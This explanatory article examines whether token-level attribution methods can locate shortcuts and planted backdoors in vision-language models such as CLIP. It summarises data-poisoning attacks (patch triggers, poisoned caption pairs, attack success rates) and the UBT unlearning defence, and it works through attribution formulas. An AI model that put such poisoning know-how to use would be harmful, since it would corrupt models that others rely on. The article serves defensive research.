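# Reliability of token-level attribution for locating shortcuts in vision-language models

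## What does it mean to locate a shortcut?

Vision-language models are neural networks that process images and text together, for example to match pictures with captions or to answer written questions about a picture. They learn from millions of image–text pairs, mostly from the web, and often learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. One way to look for shortcuts is attribution, which scores each word or image region by its contribution to the model's output. Some repair methods use these scores to choose what the model should unlearn.

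*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) provides a simple case. The researchers trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions, on about 3 million captioned images from the web. Before training, they picked 1,500 of the images at random, added a small patch to each (16 by 16 pixels in their example) and replaced its caption with one for a different object, such as "a photo of a banana". On ordinary photographs, the trained model performed like any other CLIP model trained on so little data, sorting 19.06% of test images correctly into 1,000 classes. When they added the patch to images that did not show bananas, the model classified 99.94% of them as bananas. With only 75 altered image-caption pairs, or 0.0025% of the training data, the figure was still 95.26%.

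Locating this shortcut could mean finding the patch, the 1,500 pairs, or whatever changed inside the network during training. A method that finds one of these may not find the others.

### Natural shortcuts and planted ones

Models learn most shortcuts without anyone planting them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass had been a good predictor of cows. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. Ordinary testing does not catch such failures because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain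 the same coincidences.

CLIP models have shortcuts of this kind too. On a test set that places birds against matching and conflicting backgrounds, OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly over water and 70.1% over land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). *From What to How* (2025) lists spurious visual correlations among four recurring types of CLIP failure, although they affected CLIP less than they affected simple linear classifiers.

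Natural shortcuts are hard to use for testing attribution methods because nobody knows which cue the model used for a given image. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives examples in which CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel from the surrounding water, but mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah even though the model's attention is on the animal. So accuracy alone does not reveal the cue. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is not conclusive either. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models that do worse on animals in unusual surroundings by greying out the background and cropping the image to the animal. For two of the models, the accuracy gaps of about 10 and 6 percentage points barely changed, so something other than the background must explain much of them. If an attribution map highlights the water around a bird, the map may be correct, or it may be wrong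 because the model used the shape of the bill.

This is why researchers use backdoors. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone deliberately plants by poisoning the training data, so that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, produces a chosen output. In the banana case, the trigger is the patch. Whoever planted the backdoor knows which pixels form the trigger, which training pairs taught it and which output it should produce. They can also show the model the same photograph with and without the trigger, which is much harder to do with grass or water.

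Triggers are broadly either local, like the patch, or spread over the whole image, as a faint overlay or a barely visible change to every pixel. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that models with the two kinds of backdoor are sensitive to different kinds of perturbation. The trigger's extent matters for attribution because a whole-image trigger has no small region for the scores to highlight.

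The threat is realistic. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to backdoor models like CLIP, and reached a 50% success rate by poisoning one training pair in ten thousand. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) cites earlier work in which researchers gained control of part of two large web-scraped datasets at low cost. Backdoors can also arise by accident. Huang et al. (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found one in the web captions that Bansal and colleagues used, and in a popular open-source CLIP model.

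A backdoor, however, is an easy test case. The patch has nothing to do with bananas, has sharp edges and works nearly every time. Water behind a waterbird is diffuse, carries some real information about which birds are likely, and competes with the bird itself for influence on the output. There is little reason to expect an attribution method that misses the patch to find the water, and a method that finds the patch may still miss the water.

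Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen output. Researchers normally exclude images that already belong to the target class from this second measure. A good attack and a good repair both preserve clean accuracy, but the attack brings the attack success rate close to 100% and the repair brings it close to zero. Models that write text require a different rule for counting successful attacks. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which uses a backdoor with the target "plane", counts an attack as successful if the caption mentions a plane.

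### How the models process images and text

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and the two vectors have the same length so that one can compare them. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, write the similarity score of an image $x$ and a text $t$ as

$$s(x,t) = \gamma\,\frac{f_V(x)^{\top} f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

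where $f_V$ is the image encoder, $f_T$ the text encoder and $\gamma$ a scaling factor that the model learns. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the score for images and captions that belong together and lowers it for mismatched ones in the same batch.

CLIP can use this score alone to classify images into categories for which it had no labelled training examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for every category ("a photo of a tench fish", "a photo of a banana"), computes the score of the image with each caption and picks the category with the highest score. To make CLIP classify an image as a banana, a backdoor therefore only has to turn the image vector towards the vector of the banana caption. Carlini and Terzis found that two random images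 had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model, and that putting the same patch on both raised it to 0.78, because the patch largely displaced the rest of the images' content in the vectors.

The encoders usually compute on tokens. Text encoders split a caption into word pieces and represent each as a vector. Transformer image encoders do the same with squares of the picture. ViT-B/32, a common choice for CLIP, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares of 32 by 32. A trigger of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner therefore fits inside a single token, whereas a whole-image trigger touches all 49. The image encoder in the banana experiment was a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design without such tokens, but the attack does not depend on that design. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 99.94% for a ViT-B/32 model with an optimised patch as the trigger.

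Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, each head computes weights over the tokens that token can draw on, then mixes their vectors in those proportions. A small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. Attention weights are easy to read out, and backdoors can leave visible marks in them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in backdoored language models concentrated heavily on trigger words when those were present. The pattern varied widely between heads and was clearest in the top 1%. An attention weight shows how much one token draws on another in one layer, but it doesn't measure influence on the final output.

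Generative vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns the picture into image tokens, and a connecting layer converts these into vectors the language model can process. The language model then processes them together with the words of the question and writes an answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna (*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, 2026). Developers often reuse the CLIP encoder without training it further, so a backdoor in the encoder can carry over into the combined model.

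Once a model has a shortcut, starting again with clean data is rarely an option. Large models cost too much to retrain, and, as Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, point out, existing methods of removal often damage performance on unrelated tasks. Unlearning is further training that removes a learned association without retraining the model from scratch. In its simplest form, which goes by the name of gradient ascent, it reverses the normal direction of training. For CLIP, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, collect a set $D$ of pairs that are probably poisoned and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average similarity within the set as small as possible:

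$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,t)\in D} s_{\theta}(x,t)$$

In a generative model, the equivalent step is to lower the probability of an unwanted answer. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for answers based only on the background.

Gradient ascent lowers the similarity between the image and caption of a poisoned pair, which also affects the harmless parts of both. For example, a pair may consist of a normal photograph of a dog, a patch, and a caption in which most of the words are harmless. Liu and colleagues' method, UBT, therefore uses token scores to narrow the unlearning to part of the caption.

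### The cue, the examples and the storage location

The banana shortcut's location in the input is the patch. The model answers "banana" when the patch is present and gives the same photograph its usual label when it is absent, which is about as direct as evidence gets in this field. The claim applies to one image at a time. Covering the patch corrects the answer for that image but does not change the model.

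In the training data, the shortcut is a set of 1,500 pairs. Locating them is a separate task from locating the cue, as a variant of the experiment shows. Instead of changing captions, Bansal and colleagues added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and the attack still succeeded 83.58% of the time. The cue was the same, but the examples that taught it were much harder to find. An existing method for detecting poisoned examples caught 64.66% of the 1,500 pairs with false captions but only 3 of the 1,500 with unchanged ones. Huang et al. had more success searching for outliers among the training pairs. Neither method requires knowing which part of an image is the trigger. However, finding the pairs does not by itself repair a model that has already learned from them.

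The third possibility is the storage location, meaning the attention heads, layers or weights that carry the association. Carlini and Terzis noted that training could fit a poisoned pair by moving the patched image's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's vector towards the image's. They used many different captions for the same target because they reasoned that it is simpler for training to change how the model represents one patch than how it represents dozens of sentences. Xiang and colleagues later tested where the association ends up by reproducing the attack and combining encoders from a clean and a poisoned model. The attack succeeded in 99.99% of cases with the poisoned image encoder and the clean text encoder, but in only 9.94%, about chance for a test with ten classes, with the clean image encoder and the poisoned text encoder.

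The swap identifies which encoder carries the backdoor in that model, but not which parts of the encoder are involved. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* reports that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, concentrated in the last layer, while whole-image triggers mainly affect MLPs. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) used a different technique, which describes in words what each head responds to, and also found that a patch trigger changed the heads' responses in a backdoored model but left them largely the same in a clean one. However, a component that reacts strongly to the trigger may only be passing on a signal from an earlier layer rather than storing the association itself.

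Successfully removing a shortcut does not prove that anyone has located the cue. Bansal and colleagues removed the banana backdoor by training only the image encoder on 50,000 clean, labelled photographs, after which the attack success rate was zero. They did not have to identify the patch or the poisoned pairs.

CLIP adds a complication because its output is a score for an image and a caption together, and an attribution method can divide the credit over either input. If a photograph of a dog has the patch on it and the caption is "a photo of a banana", the correct answer on the image side is the token or tokens under the patch. On the caption side, the word that matters is "banana", which is the attacker's target and not the trigger. The word also appears in many captions that have nothing to do with the attack, and it would probably score highly for an ordinary picture of a banana. A high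 score for "banana" may help an unlearning method identify which association to weaken, but it does not show whether the image contains a patch or where the patch is.

An attribution score applies to one token in one input and refers to one output, so it is most closely tied to the cue. Researchers could also compute scores for every training pair and look for suspicious patterns, or compare the scores with what they find inside the network, but both steps need evidence beyond the scores themselves. How reliably can a token score identify the cue, the pattern in the training data, or the mechanism inside the network?

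## How do attribution methods score each token?

Every attribution method starts with one input and one number that the model computes from it, such as CLIP's similarity score for a photograph and the caption "a photo of a banana". It then divides the credit for that number among the tokens. One way is to delete each token in turn and record how far the number falls. This requires a separate run of the model for every token, so deletion is more useful as a check on faster methods, which use the model's gradients, its attention weights, or both.

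In the formulas below, $y$ is the output to explain and $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$, with components $x_{i,j}$.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one component of the input changes slightly. The simplest score multiplies each component by its gradient and adds up the results for the token, as in *SkipPLUS* (2024):

$$a_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,j}}\; x_{i,j}$$

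One backward pass through the model, as in training, computes all the gradients. The score estimates how much $y$ would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming that $y$ kept changing at its current rate. The estimate would be exact for a linear model.

Plain gradients can miss a strong shortcut because neural networks are not linear. Suppose the score $y$ for "banana" rises with the strength $z$ of a trigger until $z$ reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that $y = \min(z, 1)$. At $z = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the trigger gets an attribution score of zero, although removing it would lower $y$ from 1 to 0. In *GRAINS*, a method for steering model behaviour, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give this problem, called saturation, as a reason not to use plain gradients. A backdoor that works on nearly every image may well operate in such a flat region.

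Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j} = (x_{i,j}-x'_{i,j})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\,d\alpha$$

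In the trigger example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the amount $y$ would fall. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points, each of which requires another pass through the model.

Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This property, completeness, is the method's main attraction. It also guarantees that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero score. However, completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among features. For example, if an output needs two triggers at once, $y = z_1 z_2$, with both at 1 and a baseline of 0,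 integrated gradients gives each trigger 0.5, although removing either would reduce the output to 0. Gradient times input gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1. Readers can't tell from either pair of scores that the triggers work only together. Such cases are plausible. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their defence against TrojVQA, an attack that puts triggers in both the image and the text.

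The scores also depend on the path. If $z_1$ rises to 1 first and $z_2$ follows, $z_2$ gets all the credit, and the scores still add up correctly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that every such path satisfies the same basic conditions as the straight line, except possibly symmetry. Several mathematical results single out the straight line, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

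Integrated gradients also compares the input with a baseline, usually a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero however the model uses it, so a black sticker would disappear from the map if the baseline were a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, which makes the scores easy to read as shares of the output. This is difficult with CLIP because even poor matches get substantial similarity scores. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), a blog post that works through one example, an image scores 23.4 with "a man", 22.7 with "a bald man" and still 16.1 with "a rocket in space". Integrated gradients for CLIP therefore explains the difference between the input's similarity score and the baseline's, so the user needs to know the baseline's score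 too.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the method to the vectors for image patches and words, then add up the results across each vector's components. This gives each token one score, which is positive if the token raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

Attention rollout uses no gradients. It treats an attention weight as the share of one token's content that passes to another, and follows these shares through the layers. If $A_l$ is the attention map of layer $l$, averaged over heads, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source, then

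$$R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2 \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, which adds new information to each token's old vector. Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's share of the final vector of token $i$.

Rollout takes little compute, but it assumes that only the amount of information passed between tokens matters. A head can draw heavily on a token whose vector has no effect on the output or counts against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, cite earlier work showing that rollout cannot distinguish positive contributions from negative ones, so it adds scores that should cancel. The formula also omits the MLPs. It doesn't include $y$ either, so for a photograph of a dog with the banana patch on it, rollout in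 CLIP's image encoder produces the same map whether one wants to explain "dog" or "banana".

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction. It starts with the output as the total amount of relevance and passes this back one layer at a time, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed. For a linear layer in which unit $i$ has value $x_i$ and sends it to unit $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, the basic rule is

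$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{x_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

If two units contribute 3 and −1 to a third unit with relevance 2, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns them 3 and −1. The total stays at 2, and this conservation from layer to layer is the counterpart of completeness. LRP includes the MLPs, and in this form it also keeps negative contributions. Its weakness is that users must make many choices. Each type of layer needs its own rule, and small denominators make the scores unstable, so users add a constant or switch to other rules. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways can therefore get different scores, which cannot happen with integrated gradients.

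Attention does not fit the basic rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weights $A$ and the value vectors $V$, which hold the content each token passes on. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between the two. For the output $O = AV$ of one head, the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ receives

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\,R_{ip}$$

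and the value vector of token $j$ receives a matching half. The half that goes to the weight then travels back to the tokens that determined it, so a token can earn credit for drawing the model's attention as well as for its content. The equal split is a convention, much like the straight path in integrated gradients.

AttnLRP seems to improve on rollout. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative model, by deleting the highest-scored image tokens first and tracking how likely the model's original response remained. A lower likelihood means the deleted tokens mattered more. On the visual reasoning benchmark MMStar, the average was 0.384 with AttnLRP and 0.439 with rollout.

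### The gradient-weighted attention rule

Token-level unlearning in CLIP uses a method that combines attention with gradients. In *Unlearning Backdoor Threats*, the earlier of two papers on UBT, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they use this method, the rule of Chefer and colleagues, to score the words in a caption.

The user first runs the model and selects the output $y$. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $y$ with respect to every attention weight in every head, or how much $y$ would change if one token drew slightly more on another. Multiplying this gradient by the weight itself estimates how much $y$ would fall without that link. Chefer and colleagues set the negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads:

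$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient, $\odot$ multiplies the two maps entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative entries with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads. This gives one map $\bar A$ per layer, and the rule combines them in order from the first layer to the last:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix because each token initially contains only itself. Adding to the old $R$ reflects the residual connection. The multiplication is needed because the tokens that pass on information in a later layer already contain information from other tokens.

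The first step is equivalent to computing gradient times input for each message between tokens. A head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the messages $A_{ij}v_j$ from the other tokens, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $A_{ij}$ is therefore the gradient at that output multiplied by $v_j$, and multiplying by $A_{ij}$ gives gradient times input for the message. So the rule accounts for both the value vector and the attention weight, whereas rollout uses only the weight. It also has the same saturation problem as gradient times input.

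A small example shows how the updates work. Take a caption with the tokens "photo", "banana" and end-of-text, a marker that CLIP puts after the last word. CLIP compares the image with the vector at this marker. Suppose that the first of two layers gives

$$\bar A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.3&0.2&0\\0.2&1.0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_1 = I+\bar A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&1.2&0\\0.2&1.0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

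The last column of $\bar A_1$ is zero for the two words because CLIP's text encoder lets a token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In the second and last layer, only the end-of-text row can be non-zero, since the similarity score does not depend on the other tokens' final vectors. Let that row be $(0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. The new end-of-text row of $R$ is then

$$(0.2,\,1.0,\,1) + 0.1\,(1,\,0,\,0) + 0.4\,(0.3,\,1.2,\,0) + 0.5\,(0.2,\,1.0,\,1) = (0.52,\;1.98,\;1.5)$$

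Of the 1.98 for "banana", 1.0 comes from the first layer. Another 0.48 comes from the end-of-text token drawing on "banana" in the second layer, and 0.5 comes from that token drawing on its own vector, which already contained "banana". Of the 0.52 for "photo", 0.12 reached the end-of-text token through "banana". Dropping the end-of-text token's own score of 1.5, which is of no interest, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 gives 0.21 for "photo" and 0.79 for "banana". Unlike integrated gradients scores, the original scores do not add up to the output or any other quantity of interest, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

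For text, the scores are in the row of the end-of-text token. For images, they are in the row of the class token, an extra token at the start of the sequence whose final vector represents the whole image. In ViT-B/32, this row has 50 entries, one for the class token itself and 49 for the patches, which form a 7-by-7 heat map.

The two encoders never attend to each other, so CLIP needs only this update, applied to each encoder separately. The caption affects the image scores through the gradient alone, because the output is the similarity of the two vectors. For models in which image and text tokens do attend to each other across two streams, Chefer and colleagues add further rules. When tokens of type $q$ draw on tokens of type $k$, for instance, the matrix that links them changes as follows:

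$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + (\bar R^{qq})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{kk}$$

The bar over $R$ means that each row's accumulated contributions, excluding the initial identity matrix, are rescaled to sum to 1. Without this step, the contributions would be tiny compared with the identity, because multiplying by gradients makes them small.

The number of layers the update covers is a setting, and some CLIP software uses only the last layer by default. Towhee (2022), a software library whose CLIP code builds on the original implementation, starts at layer 11 in both encoders, which is the last layer of ViT-B/32 because numbering starts at 0. The blog post on CLIP also uses only the last layer. In the example above, this would make the end-of-text row $(0.1, 0.4, 1.5)$ and the rescaled scores 0.2 and 0.8, almost the same as before. But if the first-layer entry for how strongly "banana" draws on "photo"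 were 3.0 instead of 0.3, the full calculation would give 0.45 and 0.55, while the last-layer version would still give 0.2 and 0.8.

The choice of layers affects where a trigger appears to be. By the last layer, the vector at a patch's position contains information from many other patches. A last-layer score shows where the class token picked up its information, which may not be where that information originated in the image. If earlier layers have spread the trigger's signal to neighbouring positions, the score credits those positions. Chefer and colleagues report experiments that favour combining the layers. Their paper tested VisualBERT, LXMERT, DETR and a plain vision transformer. It did not test CLIP, although the released code includes a CLIP notebook, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Liang and colleagues do not state which layers they used for UBT.

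An earlier version of the rule replaced $A$ in the formula for $\bar A$ with relevance values from LRP. Dropping LRP made the method much easier to implement and had little effect on its performance. In one test on the plain vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues removed image tokens from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The simpler rule reached 17.32, the LRP version 17.03, and rollout 20.05. When they removed the lowest-scored tokens first, where higher is better, the simpler rule reached 54.61, the LRP version 54.16, and rollout 53.10. Rollout was not far behind in either test, but both used ordinary photographs, in which the main object probably dominates any reasonable map. An image with a dog and a banana trigger contains evidence for two different answers, which puts rollout at a much greater disadvantage because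 it ignores the answer.

### What the rule leaves out

Setting negative products to zero removes all evidence against the output. A patch that strongly lowers the similarity with "banana" and a patch that has no effect both get a score of zero from that layer. This does little harm if a trigger works by raising the similarity with its target, but if the trigger works partly by suppressing the correct answer, the map for the target will miss that part. Negative scores can be informative. When Nguyen and colleagues took inputs to two text-only language models and replaced the tokens with the most negative scores with neutral ones, the models' preference for the desired answers rose substantially. Replacing the tokens with the most positive scores lowered it.

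The order of the steps also matters, because the rule removes negative values before averaging across heads. Suppose one head's link to a patch raises the output by 0.6 and another head's link lowers it by 0.6. The patch has no net effect but gets a score of 0.3, so it can outrank a token with a modest net effect.

The update has no term for MLPs, but they influence the result indirectly because the gradients pass back through them. An MLP cannot move information between tokens, so leaving it out does limited harm when identifying which token mattered. It can still amplify one part of a token's content and erase another, which $R$ does not capture. The omission matters more for whole-image triggers, which mainly affect MLPs, according to *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*.

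The rule also treats the attention pattern as fixed. A token with a conspicuous vector can attract attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. If a trigger patch draws the class token's attention away from the dog, the dog contributes less, which may be a large part of why the answer changes. The rule misses this effect because it credits the patch only for the content it passes on. AttnLRP accounts for this effect, at least in principle, by passing relevance back through the attention weights.

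A single score per token cannot fully represent interactions between tokens. The update combines effects along chains, as when "photo" gained credit through "banana", but the final score for "photo" does not show the chain. This is harmless in the caption "a photo of a banana". But if a trigger has two parts that work only together, the scores could be correct by the method's own definition and still lead a reader to think that either part would be enough.

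### Choosing the output

All gradient-based methods require choosing $y$, and different choices can give very different rankings for the same image. In CLIP, $y$ is usually the image's similarity to one caption. The made-up numbers below are the contributions of three patches from a dog photograph with a banana trigger, through one head in the last layer, before negative values are set to zero.

| Output to explain | Dog's head | Food bowl | Trigger |
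|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity with "banana" | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Similarity with "dog" | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| "Banana" minus "dog" | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

For "banana" alone, the food bowl ranks first and the trigger second. But the bowl raises the similarity with both captions, so it does little to explain why the model prefers one to the other. For "dog", the method sets the trigger's negative contribution to zero, along with all other negative contributions, and the map looks normal. For the difference in similarity between the two captions, the trigger is the only patch with a positive score. The third row is the first minus the second, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

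Choosing a probability as the output has a similar effect. In the blog post's example, the three similarity scores correspond to probabilities of 66.9% for "a man", 33.1% for "a bald man" and almost zero for the rocket. The post computes these probabilities but then uses the raw score for "a bald man" as its $y$. Had it used the probability instead, the gradient would have been roughly

$$\nabla p_{\text{bald}} \approx 0.331 \times 0.669 \times (\nabla s_{\text{bald}} - \nabla s_{\text{man}})$$

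where $s$ is the similarity score. Whatever makes the image look like a man in general would have largely cancelled out, leaving the evidence for baldness. Both maps are legitimate, but they explain different things, and a heat map published without its $y$ is hard to interpret.

When Chefer and colleagues computed the gradients for the labelled class instead of the class that the vision transformer had predicted, the area under the curve for removing the highest-scored tokens first improved from 17.32 to 16.72 (lower is better). The effect is small, presumably because the two classes are the same for most images. A baseline that used LRP only in the last layer scored 19.64 with either class, which is consistent with Chefer and colleagues' description of LRP and most of its variants as insensitive to the class.

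Someone investigating a suspicious image usually does not know the attacker's target. If the attack succeeds, the model's prediction is the target, so using that prediction as $y$ may show the trigger on the map. Using the correct label instead may hide the trigger. UBT avoids this problem because the captions of its suspected poisoned pairs already contain the target.

### Extension to generative models

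A generative model has many outputs, one for each word it writes. Yuan and colleagues describe the options: $y$ can be the probability of a single generated token, of a phrase or of the complete response. As each word depends on the image $I$, the question $q$ and the words before it, the probability of a response $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

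The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per word, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the words. Suppose that a backdoored model describes a photograph with no plane in it as "a dog sitting next to a plane". The trigger may dominate the scores for "plane", but the scores for the whole sentence also reflect the evidence for the dog and its posture. Scores for a whole response are therefore more likely to obscure a one-word shortcut when the response is longer.

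Nguyen and colleagues use a contrast between two answers, one that they want and one that they do not:

$$y = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$$

This method works like subtracting the score for "dog" from the score for "banana", but for generative models. It normally needs someone to supply both answers, although the researchers found that it still works with only one.

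The rule of Chefer and colleagues carries over fairly directly to models such as LLaVA, which place image tokens and words in one sequence. They had already applied it to VisualBERT, an older model of this kind, where one matrix $R$ covers both types of token and the basic update is enough. For a generated word, the relevant row of $R$ belongs to the position just before it, from which the model predicts that word. LVLM-Interpret (2024) is an interactive tool that applies this kind of attention and relevance analysis to generative models. GLIMPSE (2025) extends the analysis from single words to whole responses. Yuan and colleagues summarise it as aggregating gradient-weighted attention across the layers and the generated tokens.

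Aggregation is complicated because words the model has already written become inputs for the next ones. If the response continues "the plane is white", much of the credit for the second "plane" may go to the first "plane" rather than to anything in the image. A map for the second "plane" alone could then miss the trigger even though every step of the calculation was correct. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, adds up the indirect routes through intermediate words.

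The image tokens in these models also differ from the 49 patches in the earlier example because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. Scores calculated only as far back as the language model's input therefore refer to the encoder's output vectors, not to the squares of the photograph at the same positions. If the backdoor is in the encoder, tracing it to the patch requires continuing the calculation through the encoder.

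## How do scores select tokens for unlearning?

Attribution scores rank the tokens in a caption or an image, but an unlearning method also needs a way to choose which ones to train on. UBT first narrows half a million training pairs to about 71. It then scores caption words with the rule of Chefer and colleagues and applies a fixed cut-off to the scores.

### How UBT chooses the training pairs

UBT is meant for someone who runs a training platform and can inspect the training data and the finished model, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, an attacker fine-tunes OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs from the web plus 1,500 poisoned pairs, again with "banana" as the target.

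The defender first uses the original, clean CLIP model to compute the similarity between the image and caption in every pair. The 1% of pairs with the lowest similarity, about 5,000, form the suspicious set $D_{\text{susp}}$. A clean model gives a low score to a photograph of a dog with a caption about bananas, so most poisoned pairs should end up in this set, along with ordinary web images that have bad captions. Even if the set contains all 1,500 poisoned pairs, about 70% of it is clean. This step would probably miss poisoned pairs with true captions, such as the patched banana pictures in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

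To separate the two groups, the defender makes the backdoor stronger. This means training a copy of the backdoored model to overfit the suspicious pairs:

$$\theta_{\text{over}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big\{\frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{(x,t)\in D_{\text{susp}}}\big[S_\theta(x,t)-1\big]^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{normal}},\theta)\Big\}$$

$S_\theta$ is the cosine similarity between an image and its caption, without the scaling factor. The first term pulls the similarity of every suspicious pair towards 1. The second term is CLIP's usual training loss on the other 99% of the data. The model has already learned the one association that the poisoned pairs share, so these pairs should be easier to fit than thousands of unrelated mismatches. In a test with 1,000 poisoned pairs, the average similarity rose to about 0.94 for the poisoned pairs and 0.76 for the clean ones. Without the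 second term, the two groups were hard to tell apart.

The defender then ranks the suspicious pairs by their similarity in the overfitted model and keeps the top $k$:

$$D_{\text{top}} = \{(x,t)\in D_{\text{susp}} : \operatorname{rank}\big(S_{\theta_{\text{over}}}(x,t)\big)\le k\}, \qquad k=\sqrt{0.01\,|D|}$$

For 500,000 training pairs, $k$ is about 71.

### From caption scores to the unlearning set

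UBT returns to the backdoored model as it was before overfitting. It scores the words in each caption and deletes those that score below a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.1. In their examples, "A photo of a clean banana" becomes "clean banana", and "a young girl sitting beside baskets of fruit and eating a banana" becomes "baskets fruit banana". A 24-word caption about a boy running home through a plantation becomes "banana plantation".

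All three shortened captions contain the target along with other words. "Clean" comes from a standard template for zero-shot captions and has nothing to do with the backdoor. "Plantation", "baskets" and "fruit" often occur near "banana" in ordinary text, so the model's association between them and the target may be legitimate.

UBT scores captions because words are easy to separate. A whole-image trigger covers the same pixels as the object or face in the photograph, and Liu and colleagues point out that removing the trigger also removes the object or face, even if the trigger is outlined correctly.

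Let $M(t)$ be the shortened version of caption $t$. UBT combines every selected image with every selected caption, and then with every shortened caption:

$$D_{\text{mask}} = \{(x, M(t)) : (x,t)\in D_{\text{top}}\times D_{\text{top}}\}$$

$$D_{\text{unlearn}} = (D_{\text{top}}\times D_{\text{top}})\cup D_{\text{mask}}$$

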